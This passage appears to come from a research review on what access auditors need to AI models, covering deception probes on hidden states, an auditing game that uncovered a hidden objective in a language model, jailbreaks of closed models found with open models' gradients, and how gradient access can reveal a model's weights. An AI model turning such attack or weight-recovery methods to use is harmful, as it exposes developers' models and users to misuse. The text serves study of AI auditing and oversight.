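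The projection reduced the auditors' accuracy very little. Goyal and colleagues also trained simple linear classifiers on 3,000 replies, using the activations of one hidden layer in addition to the text and word probabilities. Across the four models, these classifiers scored between 0.971 and 0.997 with the projected vector and between 0.994 and 1.000 with the full vector. The largest loss was 0.023, for Mistral.

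For these comparisons, the researchers stored about 70 gigabytes of hidden states from the four models for the familiar kind of lie alone. They could do this because they had the weights and ran the models themselves. Recording the activations took only 2.4 hours of GPU time in total.

### Evidence on intervention and weight access

Goyal and colleagues did not test intervention or weight access, though they suggest adding weights and training data in later work. They mention an auditing game by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) in which teams looked for a hidden objective in a language model. A team with the weights and the training data found the objective, while a team limited to an ordinary interface did not. This suggests that deeper access can make a large difference, but it doesn't show how much the weights contributed, because the training data might have revealed the objective.

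Goyal and colleagues also cite Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2026), who found that deception probes using a model's internals were only slightly better than methods using its text. To measure what each kind of access adds, researchers would have to give similar teams the same documents and the same amount of time, but different access. Some teams could only read activations, some could change them, and some would have the weights.

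Auditors can sometimes get the advantages of weight access by using another model. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using open models' gradients to find harmful prompts, then trying the same prompts on the closed models. This demonstrates the value of gradients, but it also means that auditors could find some failures in a closed model without access to its internals. They couldn't use this method to explain the failures or to show that they had found them all.

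### How policy papers classify access

Casper and colleagues propose "de facto white-box" access, which would give auditors nearly all the tools that weights make possible without letting them copy the weights. Auditors would send programs to the developer's servers, which would run them on the model and return the results. In one version, auditors first develop their tests on a mock model that they can fully access. For audits that require unrestricted access, Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors work on site, as nuclear inspectors do. They argue that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass secrets to competitors, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

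They consider designing an interface that is comprehensive, flexible and secure to be still an open area of research. They also propose a procedure for developers to object to particular requests and have someone adjudicate.

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for evaluations of dangerous capabilities. The middle level, which they recommend for releases with significant jumps in capability, lets evaluators observe activations and logits and fine-tune the model on their own data. The highest level also lets evaluators change activations, see gradients and choose the training objective for fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues reserve it for cases such as step changes in capability or evaluations that will decide whether a company releases a model.

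Brundage and colleagues, who cover audits of whole companies as well as models, think auditors' access should depend on how much confidence the audit is meant to provide. They define four levels of assurance and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. The paper's glossary groups weights with all other internal components under white-box access. An appendix table lists activations and weights separately and describes access to the weights as "privacy-preserving".

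| Permission | Casper and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing logits or word probabilities | Grey-box | Grey-box | Grey-box |
| Reading some activations | Grey-box | Grey-box | No level given |
| Changing activations | De facto white-box | White-box | No level given |
| Fine-tuning through an interface | De facto white-box | Grey-box, or white-box with a custom objective | No level given |
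| Seeing all the weights | White-box | Not listed | White-box |

"White-box access" can therefore mean very different things. A developer could provide everything on Charnock and colleagues' white-box list while keeping the weights on its own servers, but white-box access as Casper and colleagues use the term includes the ability to copy the weights. Charnock and colleagues are also inconsistent about changing activations. They list it only under white-box access, but their discussion of grey-box access includes latent-space attacks, which require it.

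These labels don't measure how easily an auditor could reconstruct the weights. By Charnock and colleagues' definition, reading the inputs and outputs of every linear layer is grey-box access, and permission to add a few fixed vectors would count as white-box, but the grey-box access reveals far more about the weights. The three papers aren't independent, since Casper is an author of all of them. None reports an experiment comparing levels of access.

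### What supports the warning about recovered weights

Charnock and colleagues warn that access to activations and gradients could let evaluators recover a model's parameters. They cite three papers, but none describes recovering weights from activations that a developer had let outsiders read. Milli and colleagues (2018) used gradients of a network's output with respect to its input. The attacks by Carlini, Paleka and colleagues and by Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues relied on services' ordinary outputs. The attack on shuffled activations is better evidence for the warning, but it came out six months after Charnock and colleagues' paper.

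The warning about gradients is justified for a reason similar to the one for activations. If a linear layer computes y = xW and g is the gradient at its output, then the gradient at its input is

gWᵀ.

The gradient at a layer's input gives another linear equation in the weights. For example, suppose the layer's weight matrix has rows (2, −1) and (1, 3). Setting g, the gradient at the layer's output, to (1, 0) selects the first output, and the resulting gradient at the input is (2, −1), the first row of the matrix.

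In GPT-2, the gradient of a token's logit with respect to the final normalised vector equals that token's row in the token table. An auditor who requested this gradient for all 50,257 tokens could recover the whole table, which holds 31 per cent of the model's weights, from a single prompt. They wouldn't need to read any activations or logits, so a developer that restricts those readings to protect the weights has to restrict gradients too.
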